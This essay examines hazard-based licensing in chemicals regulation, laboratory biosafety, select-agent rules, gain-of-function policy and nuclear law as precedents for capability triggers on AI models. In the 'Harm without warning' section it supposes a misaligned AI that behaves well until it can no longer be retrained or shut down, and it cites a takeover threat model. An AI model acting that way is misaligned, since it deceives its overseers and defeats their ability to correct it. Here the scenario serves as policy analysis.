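# Licensing by hazard in biosafety, nuclear power and medicine as a precedent for AI capability triggers

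## Why some activities are restricted before they cause harm

Licensing by hazard means restricting an activity because of the harm it could do, before it has caused any. The best-known cases are in biology, nuclear power and medicine. Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes must contain them with physical, technical and procedural barriers, which get stricter as the organisms get more dangerous. Governments and research funders review certain experiments before they begin, because the work might produce a pathogen more dangerous than the original. Nobody may run a nuclear reactor, or hold more than modest amounts of nuclear material, without a licence from a nuclear regulator. A company may not sell a new drug until a regulator has accepted its test results. Researchers, legislators and some AI companies have proposed similar restrictions for the most capable AI models, and a few are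 now in force.

Driving illustrates the terms used in these rules. A car is a hazard because it can kill, however unlikely that is. Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and it varies with the driver, the speed, the brakes and the road. A car in a locked garage is still a hazard but poses almost no risk. A licence is an authority's permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. A trigger is the fact that brings a restriction into force. For drivers, the trigger is taking a motor vehicle onto a public road, so an unlicensed driver who does this breaks the law even if they drive carefully and never crash.

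### Hazard or risk

European chemical regulators have argued since the 1970s over whether to base rules on hazard or risk. *Risk versus Hazard* (Löfstedt 2011) drew on 45 interviews with regulators, policymakers and industry representatives in eight EU countries and at the European Commission, and found no consensus. Britain leaned towards risk and Sweden towards hazard, and agencies within a single country disagreed with one another.

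The argument for regulating by risk is that a test based on hazard alone would restrict too much. *The Risk Versus Hazard Debate* (Chakraborty, 2012) reports that Löfstedt told an Oxford panel that hazard-based rules could end up banning petrol, cars and even computers, since all of them can hurt people. Dave Bench, then chief scientist of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, told the same panel that an authority can often leave a hazard in place and reduce people's exposure to it. The House of Lords took a similar view of everyday accidents in *Bolton v Stone* (1951), when it refused damages to someone hit in the road by a ball from a cricket ground. It held that a mere possibility of injury was not enough and that the claimant had to show a greater probability.

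ChemSec, a campaign group, argues in *Hazard and risk in EU chemicals legislation* (2026) for regulating chemicals by hazard because the data needed for a proper risk calculation rarely exist, and products stay on sale while those data are missing. According to the group, nobody knows where all the hazardous chemicals are, people absorb many of them at once, and some substances that cause cancer have no safe dose.

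Both sides cite bisphenol A, a chemical used in hard plastics and can linings. In the early 1990s researchers found that it leached from plastic laboratory bottles into water, and some American studies then reported effects on laboratory animals at low doses. The European Food Safety Authority thought those studies were weak because the samples were small, the results did not reproduce, and the researchers had mostly injected the chemical instead of feeding it to the animals. In September 2010 it saw no convincing reason to change its tolerable daily intake of 50 micrograms per kilogram of body weight, the amount a person can consume every day for life without appreciable risk. Eight weeks later the European Commission decided to ban the chemical from baby bottles anyway. Löfstedt's slides, *Risk versus hazard*, classify the ban as a hazard-based decision by a body that called itself science-based.

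Later assessments gave the ban more support. EFSA cut the tolerable intake to 4 micrograms in 2015 and to 0.2 nanograms in 2023. EFSA's *Bisphenol A in food is a health risk* describes the 2023 limit as about 20,000 times lower than the 2015 one, and it is 250,000 times lower than the level EFSA defended in 2010. The European Commission (2024) announced a much wider prohibition in *Commission adopts ban of Bisphenol A in food contact materials*. But Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment disputes the new limit, according to *EFSA Significantly Lowers Tolerable Daily Intake of BPA; BfR Disagrees*, so it remains uncertain how much harm the early ban prevented. ChemSec, a campaign group, claims that the EU has never acted too early on a harmful chemical, but cases like this one, where later evidence supported an early ban, are easier to find than bans that turned out to be pointless.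 Governments also apply their principles unevenly. One British regulator complained to Löfstedt that Sweden wanted blanket bans on substances it had no stake in, but turned to risk assessment when the contaminated product was its own fermented herring.

A rule can use hazard to ban something or to decide who needs a licence, and separating these uses resolves part of the dispute over regulating by hazard. Under the EU pesticide regulation that came into force in June 2011, a substance must pass hazard tests before its risk is assessed, so a dangerous property alone can end the application. Driving law uses hazard only to decide who must apply for a licence, and an examiner then assesses the risk posed by the individual driver. Licensing regimes mostly work like driving law, and Löfstedt's objection about petrol and cars has much less force against a licence than against a ban.

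### Rules in advance and liability afterwards

A firm that hurts people can expect a lawsuit, and the expectation alone gives it some reason to take care, so a licence needs a further justification. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gave an influential one. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations that decide whether rules made in advance or liability afterwards will control a danger better:

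- **Who knows the danger better.** A firm usually understands its own plant better than an official does, which favours liability. An authority may still know something about a hazard that no single firm has studied.
- **Whether the injurer could pay.** A firm that cannot pay for the full harm has too little reason to prevent it.
- **Whether anyone would sue.** Victims may be unable to trace the harm to its source, or each may lose too little to bother.
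- **Administrative cost.** Here liability has the advantage. As Shavell, in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, later argued, courts examine a firm's conduct only when harm has occurred, whereas a regulator has to check compliance whether or not anything has gone wrong.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, turns the points about payment and lawsuits into a formula. Let *x* be what a firm spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of care, and *h* the harm an accident would do. Society does best when *x + p(x)h* is as small as possible. The firm, however, can lose no more than its assets, *y*, and faces a suit only with probability *q*. It therefore minimises

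*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*,

where min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. If a suit is certain and the assets cover the harm, the two sums coincide and the firm takes the right amount of care. Otherwise it takes too little.

Some invented figures show how wide the gap can get. A firm worth $10 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, and it could halve that chance by spending $1 billion.

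| | Without the precaution | With it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster | 1% | 0.5% | |
| Expected harm (chance × $1 trillion) | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Firm's expected liability (chance × $10 billion) | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |

The precaution costs $1 billion and is worth $5 billion to society, but it would save the firm only $50 million, so the firm declines. If victims had only a 50% chance of bringing a suit, the firm's saving would drop to $25 million. A precaution that made the disaster smaller but no less likely could save the firm nothing. For example, the firm gains nothing from cutting the harm from $1 trillion to $500 billion, because either amount would bankrupt it.

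If a suit were certain, the firm would find the precaution worth buying once it had $200 billion to lose. AI companies are worth more than that, at least on paper. An opinion article that Common Dreams published in October 2026 cites a valuation near $2 trillion for the planned share offering of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. But most of such a valuation reflects expected future profits, and a disaster caused by the firm would probably destroy much of it before a court could award it to the victims. The article also raises a more basic problem, which is that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all depend on somebody being able to pay for the harm afterwards. Nobody could do so after an existential catastrophe, and extinction would reduce *q* in Shavell's notation to zero.

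Compulsory insurance can close some of the gap. America's Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required reactor operators to buy as much private insurance as they could get and to share the cost of an accident at any operator's plant, and it capped their liability. The blogger aashishreddy credits this arrangement with giving insurers and rival operators a reason to watch each plant's safety. In the same essay, aashishreddy doubts that insurers could yet do as much for AI, because models change quickly, there is no record of past catastrophes from which to price a premium, and several people might be involved between a model's output and an engineered outbreak. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) adds that capping liability does not limit the harm.

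Regulation also has a defect in Shavell's model. The regulator cannot see how dangerous each firm is, so it sets one standard for all of them, at the level of care that would suit a firm of average danger. Safer firms then take too much care and more dangerous ones too little. Regulation is still better than liability if firms' assets or the chance of a suit are low enough, or if the firms are much alike. Where liability still deters firms somewhat, Shavell found it best to use both, with a laxer standard than regulation alone would need, because the fear of being sued pushes the more dangerous firms to exceed the minimum. For the firm in the table, liability contributes almost nothing. On this account, regulation seems to suit a small number of AI developers building rather similar models, though the case for it would be weaker if the regulator understood the technology poorly.

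### Harm without warning

In Shavell's basic model, firms know the risks they create. With AI, even the developer might not see the danger in time. A misaligned system, meaning one whose aims differ from what its developers intended, might be capable enough to understand its situation. It would then have a reason to behave well until people could no longer retrain it or switch it off, so its good conduct would not help observers distinguish it from a safe system. A rule that applied only after the first offence would then come too late. Kierans and colleagues, who compare an AI takeover to a reactor meltdown, similarly argue that a misaligned system with access to critical infrastructure could do widespread damage before anyone was able to intervene, and that the danger may arise during training, before the model has any customers.

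If conduct is no guide, the leading alternative is to base the rule on what the model can do. A capability trigger brings restrictions into force when a model can do some stated dangerous thing, such as materially helping someone to make a biological weapon, even if it has never done so and whatever the developer wants it for. The stated ability is the capability threshold, and in the terms of chemicals policy the trigger is based on hazard. A use-based trigger depends instead on what people do with the system. Software that ranks job applicants may call for rules because of how employers use it, whereas the general-purpose model underneath may call for them because of what it could do, whoever uses it. The EU's AI Act already makes this distinction.

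Critics can reply that this restricts people on the basis of conjecture, since nobody has watched an AI system hide its aims until it was beyond control. They can add that if good behaviour is not accepted as evidence of safety, no record of it, however long, could get the restriction lifted. The restriction also does harm even if the danger is not real. Löfstedt complained that officials sometimes ban chemicals they assume are hazardous, without testing them or weighing the benefits lost. Bench warned that avoiding one risk can expose people to others. A model that is withheld cannot help anyone find a drug or repair insecure software, and a uniform rule would restrict harmless models along with dangerous ones.

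This is a serious objection to any rule that rests on suspicion about a system's motives. It is weaker against a capability trigger, because testers can look for a capability, and a model that lacks it can be exempted, though this works only as far as the tests are reliable. The premise about warning may also be too pessimistic, since a system too weak to deceive people well might try it early and get caught. On cost, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that court errors create a litigation risk that also discourages useful activity, and that safety standards announced in advance can encourage such activity by reducing that risk. The cost of a trigger depends largely on what it requires, since an order to run more tests costs far less than a prohibition and does far less damage if it is mistaken.

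### Before the product and before the disaster

Regulators can restrict each product or experiment before it hurts anyone, as drug and nuclear regulators routinely do. Legislatures can also create the regime itself before there has been a disaster, but there are fewer precedents for that. American drug law grew out of a poisonous medicine that killed patients in 1937 and the birth defects that thalidomide caused around 1960. It is a good precedent for testing every new drug before sale, but not for passing a law based on a forecast, which is what advocates of licensing AI models before any AI catastrophe are asking for.

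When Congress opened nuclear power to private industry in 1954, it did so only under federal licence, as Common Dreams points out. No commercial reactor had yet had an accident, but the bombing of Hiroshima nine years earlier had made the hazard clear. The biologists who met at Asilomar in California in 1975 had less evidence of danger. They agreed on precautions for gene-splicing when it was not known to have made anyone ill.

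## Biosafety levels and the classification of organisms

The biologists at Asilomar called for stricter containment of experiments that looked more dangerous. Laboratories were already treating natural microbes in much the same way. The modern system has two scales, each running from 1 to 4. Risk groups rank organisms by the harm they do to people. Biosafety levels (BSLs) rank laboratories by how well they keep organisms away from the staff and the outside world. Anthropic later modelled its AI Safety Levels on the BSLs.

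### From risk group to biosafety level

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, keeps the main American list of risk groups. The list forms part of the NIH Guidelines, which govern work with genetic material that scientists have joined together or made from scratch. NIH (2024) heads it "Classification of Human Etiologic Agents on the Basis of Hazard", which is more accurate than the name "risk group", because the groups take no account of how a laboratory will handle the organism. NIH looks at the likely effect on a healthy adult, as the University of Oregon's *Safety Considerations* explains to researchers there, and at whether doctors can prevent or treat the disease:

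- Group 1 organisms do not cause disease in healthy adults.
- Group 2 organisms cause disease that is rarely serious and often preventable or treatable.
- Group 3 organisms cause serious or lethal disease, for which a vaccine or treatment may exist.
- Group 4 organisms are likely to cause serious or lethal disease, usually with no vaccine or treatment.

The World Health Organization (WHO) used similar groups in its older manuals but also considered the danger to the wider community, which depends on how easily an infection spreads.

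The organism's risk group is only a starting point, and the laboratory next assesses the work it plans to do. Stony Brook University tells its researchers to look up how the organism spreads, how large a dose causes infection and which species it can infect. They then look for dangerous steps in the procedure, such as using needles, handling infected animals, growing large volumes or anything that throws fine droplets into the air. They choose a biosafety level only after these checks. For work under the NIH Guidelines, an institutional biosafety committee reviews the choice. The committee has at least five members, two of them from outside the institution.

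The level then settles what the laboratory must have:

| Level | Typical organism | Equipment and practice | Building | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli* | Open bench | Ordinary laboratory with a sink | Training in the procedures, under a scientist's supervision |
| BSL-2 | *Salmonella* | Safety cabinet for steps that may splash or create droplets | Restricted entry during work | Training in handling pathogens |
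| BSL-3 | Tuberculosis bacterium | Safety cabinet for all open handling | Two sets of self-closing doors, with air flowing inwards | Training with potentially lethal organisms, health monitoring |
| BSL-4 | Ebola virus | Sealed cabinets, or full-body suits with their own air supply | Isolated zone with filtered air, treated waste and a shower on the way out | Specialised training for the most dangerous organisms |

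A safety cabinet is a partly enclosed bench that draws air away from the worker and filters it.

One example is the bacterium *Francisella tularensis*, which causes tularaemia, or rabbit fever. People catch it from ticks, infected animals and contaminated water or dust, and breathing in as few as ten or so bacteria can cause infection. The disease can kill, but antibiotics usually cure it and patients do not pass it to one another, so NIH puts the bacterium in Risk Group 3.

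*Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, the American manual published by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and NIH, recommends different biosafety levels for different kinds of work with *F. tularensis*, the bacterium that causes tularaemia. If the bacterium's risk group fixed the level, every laboratory that handled it would need BSL-3. BMBL recommends BSL-2 when a hospital laboratory first handles blood from a feverish patient who may have tularaemia. Once the laboratory has grown a culture that might be *F. tularensis*, the work moves up to BSL-3, because a culture holds far more bacteria than the blood did and careless handling could put an infectious dose into the air. The live vaccine strain, which scientists have weakened, can stay at BSL-2 unless someone is working with it at high concentration.

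The barriers match the way the infection travels. The technician's main danger is breathing in droplets, and the cabinet and the inward airflow both keep them from reaching people.

### Why the WHO loosened the link

In practice, many people skipped the assessment and chose the biosafety level that matched the risk group number. The University of Illinois warns its staff that the two scales "correlate with but do not equate to" each other. In a draft of the fourth edition of its manual, the WHO acknowledged that its earlier manuals had led people to think that the risk group directly determined the biosafety level, because they classified organisms and laboratories on parallel scales. It pointed out that the actual risk also depends on the procedure and the competence of the people carrying it out.

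The final version, the WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual*, appeared in 2020 and recommends that laboratories balance safety measures against the actual risk, case by case. It replaces the four levels with core requirements for all laboratories, heightened control measures for riskier work and maximum containment for the most dangerous. A laboratory testing a sample in which the virus is dead might need only the core requirements, while one growing the same virus would need much more. This flexibility matters most in poorer countries, where a rule requiring BSL-3 for every Group 3 organism could stop useful testing or leave a hospital with an expensive ventilation system it could not maintain.

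The change also makes compliance harder to check. An inspector can see in a minute whether a Group 3 organism is in a BSL-3 room, but needs time and expertise to judge whether a risk assessment was sound. A laboratory that is short of money or in a hurry has a reason to conclude that its work is safer than it is. The United States kept the four levels, but CDC describes assessing the risk of each particular protocol as the core principle of the US manual, because no single document could cover every combination of dangers and precautions.

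### Guidance, grant conditions and law

BMBL is advisory, so ignoring it does not in itself break American law, although its editors recognise that some people use it as a regulation. The NIH Guidelines have more force because institutions accept them in return for grants, and NIH can suspend or withdraw funding from an institution that breaks them. But they apply only when researchers alter or synthesise genetic material, so a laboratory that grows an unmodified pathogen can fall outside them.

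Federal biosafety policy and guidance generally do not cover privately funded research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*. The Service, which advises Congress, found no overarching federal law on laboratory biosafety with enforceable penalties, apart from the rules on "select agents". Some companies follow the NIH Guidelines anyway, and the Guidelines have a section on voluntary compliance that includes protection for trade secrets.

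The select agent rules are the closest thing in American biosafety to a licence. Congress put them into roughly their present form in 2002, months after someone had posted anthrax spores to newsrooms and senators' offices and killed five people. Their trigger is possession of an organism or toxin on a government list, which includes *F. tularensis*, Ebola virus, smallpox virus and ricin. The Federal Select Agent Program, which CDC runs jointly with the Department of Agriculture, enforces them as follows:

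1. The institution applies for registration, naming the agents, the people who will handle them, the rooms and the work.
2. The FBI checks each person against official records. Anyone who has been convicted of a serious crime, uses illegal drugs or is in the country unlawfully, for example, cannot have access. A clearance lasts three years.
3. Inspectors visit before the programme issues a certificate, and afterwards they may come without warning.
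4. The institution needs permission for each transfer and must report any theft, loss or release immediately.

At the end of 2024 the programme had 230 registered institutions and 8,902 people with clearance. It carried out 196 inspections that year and turned away 18 people after the FBI checks. It did not suspend or revoke any registrations. The programme takes this as a sign that most institutions comply, though lenient inspections could produce the same figures. Registration can also take years. One of the seven applications the programme approved in 2024 dated from 2019.

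The select agent list deals largely with theft and misuse, whereas the biosafety levels deal with accidents. Botulinum toxin, for example, cannot spread from person to person, but someone could steal it and poison people with it. Of the 230 institutions, 65 had approval for work at BSL-2 and only eight at BSL-4.

### Asilomar and the retreat from it

The levels in the table apply to organisms whose effects doctors have seen. Recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different sources, had no record of effects in the early 1970s.

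In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers worldwide to pause certain kinds of gene-splicing. The following February, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar. They agreed that most of the work could resume under containment that matched its estimated danger, but that some experiments should wait.

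NIH issued the first Guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4. They also required "biological containment" for many experiments, which meant using bacteria weakened so that they could hardly survive outside the laboratory. They banned some work altogether, including cloning DNA from the most dangerous pathogens and cloning genes for potent toxins. The Guidelines applied only to those who took NIH money, so in 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, passed an ordinance that extended them to everyone in the city, including private companies.

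Researchers then investigated whether the feared danger was real. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists in gut bacteria concluded that *E. coli* K-12, the standard laboratory strain, colonised the human gut too poorly to cause an epidemic. Scientists at NIH tried to produce something like the disaster Berg's critics had imagined. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice at tiny doses, into K-12 and gave the living bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. Bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not infect the mice, and other versions of the spliced DNA were far less infectious than the virus.

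NIH relaxed the Guidelines at the end of 1978 and again in 1980 and 1982. By 1982, most recombinant DNA experiments needed only the lowest level of containment or were exempt. The current Guidelines still exempt many experiments with E. coli K-12. They also still treat cultures of more than ten litres separately, but a local committee can now approve them.

Critics, among them James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the alarm had been a mistake. They have a point, since the precautions delayed useful work and no one has shown that they prevented any illness. But nobody had done the polyoma experiment in 1975, and the rules delayed work by a few years at most. The rules could end quickly because the fear was specific enough to test on mice, and because NIH could change a condition of its grants without going to Congress. NIH has continued to revise them, and the 2024 edition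 lists 28 amendments since June 1994. It was also lucky that the organism was K-12. Tests on a hardier organism might have come out differently, and the same arrangement would then have kept the restrictions in place.

### What the accident figures can and cannot show

Robert Pike, an American microbiologist who collected cases of laboratory-acquired infection for decades, counted 4,079 worldwide between 1930 and 1978, of which 168 were fatal. Harding and Byers searched the literature of the next 20 years and found 1,267 infections and 22 deaths. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell et al., 2024) reports 309 infected people, eight deaths and 16 escapes from laboratories.

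These totals cannot show whether the accident rate fell, because nobody knows how many people were working with pathogens in each period. Most countries also have no compulsory register of such infections, so reviewers can find only the cases that somebody chose to publish. The reviews are more useful for showing what kinds of accident happen. *Salmonella* Typhimurium, a common cause of food poisoning that laboratories usually handle at BSL-2, accounted for 154 of the 309 infections. Few people would rank it among the most hazardous organisms, and it probably caused so many of the infections because many people work with it, including students. Accidents with more hazardous organisms matter because they can seriously harm people outside the laboratory. In 2004 researchers at a virology institute in Beijing caught SARS, apparently because someone had failed to kill the virus before it went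 to a less protected laboratory. Nine people fell ill in the outbreak, and the mother of one researcher died.

The American select agent figures are more complete, because reporting is compulsory. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program received 273 reports of releases, nine of losses and none of thefts. A "release" can be a needlestick, a bite from an infected animal or a spill outside a safety cabinet, and few releases involve anything leaving the building. The programme judged that 231 of the releases had exposed somebody at work, but nobody became ill. The year before, it received 215 reports and recorded one sick worker, who did not infect anyone else. Since 2003 the programme has recorded no deaths among laboratory workers and no illness among the public from work with select agents in regulated laboratories.

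Who sent in the reports is as interesting as how many there were:

| Releases in 2024 | Registered institutions | Unregistered laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 83 | 190 |
| People who received medical checks or treatment | 69 | 876 |

The unregistered laboratories are mostly those that diagnose patients. A technician may open a seemingly routine sample on an ordinary bench and learn days later that it contained *F. tularensis* or something equally dangerous. By then, several colleagues may have been exposed. Laboratories reported 214 identifications of *F. tularensis* to CDC in 2024, 145 of them from human specimens. The law requires a laboratory to report what it has found and then register, hand the organism over or destroy it. But a rule triggered by possession of a listed organism gives little protection until someone identifies it.

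The clean record since 2003 counts only recognised releases, so it could miss many of the events that make people ill. Fewer than a fifth of the infections that Pike collected followed a known accident. The record also leaves out strains excluded from the select agent rules. In 2009 Malcolm Casadaban, a geneticist at the University of Chicago, died of plague after working with a weakened strain that the government had excluded because it was supposed to be harmless to people. The strain was weak because it could not take up enough iron, and Casadaban had an undiagnosed condition that overloaded his body with iron. The risk groups, like the exclusion, are based on the danger to a healthy adult.

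### American policy in 2025 and 2026

The NIH Guidelines are about 50 years old, and NIH plans to replace them. Its first step, in March 2025, was to tell institutions to publish the minutes of their biosafety committee meetings from June onwards (University of Maine, *Biosafety*, 2025). It launched a wider overhaul that September (NIH, 2025) and published a draft policy in August 2026, which is open for comment until 19 October (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026).

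The main change is to the trigger, which in the draft covers research with any natural microbe that causes human disease, along with toxins, prions and genetically modified cells and organisms other than plants. A laboratory that only grows unaltered pathogens would therefore come under the policy. The policy would remain a condition of funding, so a company with no NIH money would still be exempt. An institution that accepts any NIH money would have to apply the policy to all its research of this kind, whoever funds it.

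The draft also moves decisions about less dangerous work away from NIH. NIH (2026) compares the old and new rules:

| | Current Guidelines | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| Lowering containment | NIH must approve | NIH must approve the first request for a Group 3 or 4 organism; the local committee decides the rest |
| Low-risk experiments | The full committee must review them where approval is needed | One member or a few can approve some classes |
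| Accidents | Significant ones go to NIH; outsiders can request the reports | More serious ones go to NIH; the institution must post all reports on its website |
| Assurance to NIH | Annual update on the committee | Written promise to comply, which NIH approves for four years |

Putting every report online would help outsiders compare institutions, which they can hardly do now. It might also discourage staff from reporting mistakes that would embarrass their employer. An institution would have a conflict of interest in deciding whether a bite or a spill was too minor to report to NIH.

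The select agent rules have changed less. The law requires a regular review of the list, and the latest revision took effect in January 2025. As part of that revision, *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication* (2024), by the Department of Agriculture's inspection service (APHIS), revised the entries for threats to animals and plants. Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026) reports that a separate White House policy of July 2026 restricts certain dangerous experiments based on their possible consequences instead of a short list of pathogens.

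### When a list of organisms is enough

A list of organisms works as a trigger because a laboratory that orders or grows a pathogen usually knows which one it has and can confirm it with a genetic test. The laboratory can also predict from the name how the organism will behave. *F. tularensis* infected people through the air decades ago and still can, so a classification that took specialists years to agree on stays useful for a long time. Filtered air and closed doors also stop a microbe whether or not anyone understands its biology in detail.

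The first two of these advantages are missing when an organism is new. When SARS-CoV-2 appeared in late 2019, no list contained it and nobody knew how deadly it was. CDC reasoned from related viruses and advised BSL-2 for routine tests on patients' samples and BSL-3 for growing the virus. NIH (2013) warned that an organism missing from Groups 2, 3 and 4 does not automatically belong in Group 1, and that the laboratory must assess it from its known and potential properties and its relationship to organisms on the list. This works tolerably well for an organism with close relatives, but helps much less with one unlike anything studied before.

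Altered organisms are harder to classify because an organism can keep its name while its behaviour changes. The select agent programme can exempt a weakened strain, though it refused the one new request it received in 2024, for a form of African swine fever virus. If a change might make an organism more dangerous, the programme needs a rule about the experiment as well as the organism. Laboratories need approval before starting "restricted experiments", which include giving a listed microbe resistance to a drug that doctors or vets rely on to control it, and combining SARS-CoV-2 with the virulence factors of the original SARS virus. In 2024 the programme received only two requests for restricted experiments, both to make botulinum toxin by genetic engineering, and approved them.

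In its request for comments on the draft policy, NIH asks whether risk groups are still a useful baseline for assessing risk, "particularly when agents are being genetically modified".

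## Review of experiments by what they might produce

Since 2012 the American government's rules on altered organisms have also restricted some experiments because of their expected results. The government began with "dual-use research of concern", meaning useful work in the life sciences whose results someone could use to cause serious harm. For example, a study of how a virus gets past a vaccine may help improve the vaccine, but may also show someone how to defeat it.

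Most of the argument has been about "gain of function". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), the term covers any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, and such changes often happen in nature. The policies apply to the small part of this research that could make a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or resist treatment.

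### The bird flu experiments

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. NIH had funded both projects. People rarely caught H5N1, and nearly always from birds, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it.

That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government, asked the journals to leave out the details. Flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to pause such work, and did so for a year. In March 2012 the board read revised versions of the papers and changed its mind, and the journals published both.

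Anthony Fauci, then head of the NIH institute for infectious diseases (NIAID), defended the experiments by arguing that a pandemic was more likely to start in nature than in a laboratory and that scientists needed to stay ahead of it. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist and longstanding critic of this research, objects in *The Fauci factor* (2026) that nobody had weighed the risks against the benefits beforehand, and that the next pandemic came from a coronavirus anyway. His point about the coronavirus is not very strong, since work on bird flu could be worthwhile even if another virus causes the next pandemic. But he is right about the order of events, because the viruses already existed by the time the NSABB looked at the experiments, and it could advise only on how much to publish.

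### From a list of agents to a list of results

In March 2012 the government issued a policy on dual-use research that it paid for. The policy applied to 15 agents and toxins, among them H5N1, Ebola virus and *F. tularensis*, and to experiments that could have one of seven results:

1. The agent does more harm.
2. It gets past immunity or a vaccine.
3. It resists drugs or escapes detection.
4. It survives longer or spreads more easily.
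5. It infects different species or tissues.
6. People, animals or plants become more susceptible to it.
7. An extinct or eradicated agent exists again.

Most of these came from a 2004 report by the National Academies, as Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, points out. A project needed both a listed agent and a listed result to come under the policy, so work on the original SARS virus escaped it. Later policies kept much the same results and changed what went with them:

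| Policy | Which organisms | Which results | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, extended in 2014 | 15 listed agents | The seven above | A plan to reduce the risk |
| Funding pause, October 2014 | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Worse disease or easier spread in mammals | No new federal money |
| Framework of 2017 | Any | A pathogen likely to spread widely among people and make them seriously ill | Review by the health department before funding |
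| Policy of 2024 | A longer list for Category 1, any for Category 2 | Dual-use results for Category 1, a more dangerous pandemic pathogen for Category 2 | Review, stricter for Category 2 |
| Executive order, May 2025 | Any | The seven, with serious consequences for society | Suspension |
| Policy of July 2026 | Any | The seven, with serious consequences for society | A ban, or review by one federal body |

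The 2014 pause followed accidents in government laboratories that summer, in which CDC staff mishandled anthrax and a bird flu virus. It ended when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, adopted the 2017 framework. Under it, a funding agency had to refer any proposal "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, meaning one made more transmissible or more virulent. An HHS panel then gave advice, which The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says* describes as nonbinding.

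President Trump signed an order to replace the 2024 policy on 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that NIH withdrew its instructions for applying the policy, although universities had already prepared for it. Four days after the order, no other federal agency had told researchers what to do instead. The order called for a new policy within 120 days, but officials took more than a year.

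### What applies in late 2026

The White House approved the replacement on 20 July 2026 and released it eight days later. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) sorts experiments by how likely one of the seven results is:

- If the work seeks or achieves such a result, or has a "substantial risk" of achieving it, and the consequences for society could be serious, no federal agency may fund it.
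- If experts would expect the result with "non-trivial likelihood", an independent review body must first check that the work does not belong in the banned class.
- If the result is technically possible but highly unlikely, the work can go ahead as usual.

The policy does not quantify either likelihood. The older list exempted work that defeats a vaccine if the work had a clinical or agricultural justification, but the policy drops that exemption. Under a footnote, any contribution to medical countermeasures should now be weighed against the possible harm.

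Agencies have until 18 October to set up the review body and until mid-November to issue guidance. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own committees. The suspension that began under the 2025 order continues until both the review body and the guidance exist. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirms that every project NIH has flagged as potentially dangerous stays paused until then, and NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* still listed them as paused in early September. The ban therefore already applies, but the procedure for clearing borderline work does not yet seem to be running.

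Like the NIH Guidelines, the policy is a condition of funding. An institution that takes federal money for the life sciences must check all its research in the field and report privately funded cases once a year. The U.S. government encourages everyone else to follow the same procedures and warns that ignoring them may affect future grants. It acknowledges that stopping privately funded work would require new legislation.

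### One experiment under review

To find out how tuberculosis bacteria might become resistant to a new drug, a university laboratory would expose the bacteria to the drug and study the survivors. Drug developers do this kind of work routinely, because doctors need to know how soon a medicine might stop working.

The lead scientist must determine whether the work falls under the policy and state the answer in writing before applying for funding. Drug resistance is one of the seven results, and here the scientist expects it, so the answer depends on whether the consequences for society could be serious. They probably could not be if several other drugs would still cure the infection, but they might be if the laboratory started with a strain that already resisted most of those drugs.

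If the scientist thinks the policy may apply, a university committee helps compare the risks and benefits. The committee has at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. The funding agency checks the scientist's statement and can flag a project that the university missed. If the agency wants to fund the work, the proposal goes to the federal review body, which should answer within 90 days. The agency then decides whether to fund it.

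The university must also submit a plan to change the experiment so that it cannot produce a banned result, perhaps by using a weakened strain. The review lets the work proceed only after the scientists have removed the worst of the hazard, whereas an ordinary licence, such as a driving licence, lets someone do a hazardous thing carefully.

If the bacteria unexpectedly spread more easily as well, the scientist would have to stop at once and tell the university and the agency within 24 hours. Someone who fails to recognise and report such a result can lose federal funding for up to five years. But a laboratory measuring drug resistance may never test how well its bacteria spread, so it could make a more dangerous strain without noticing.

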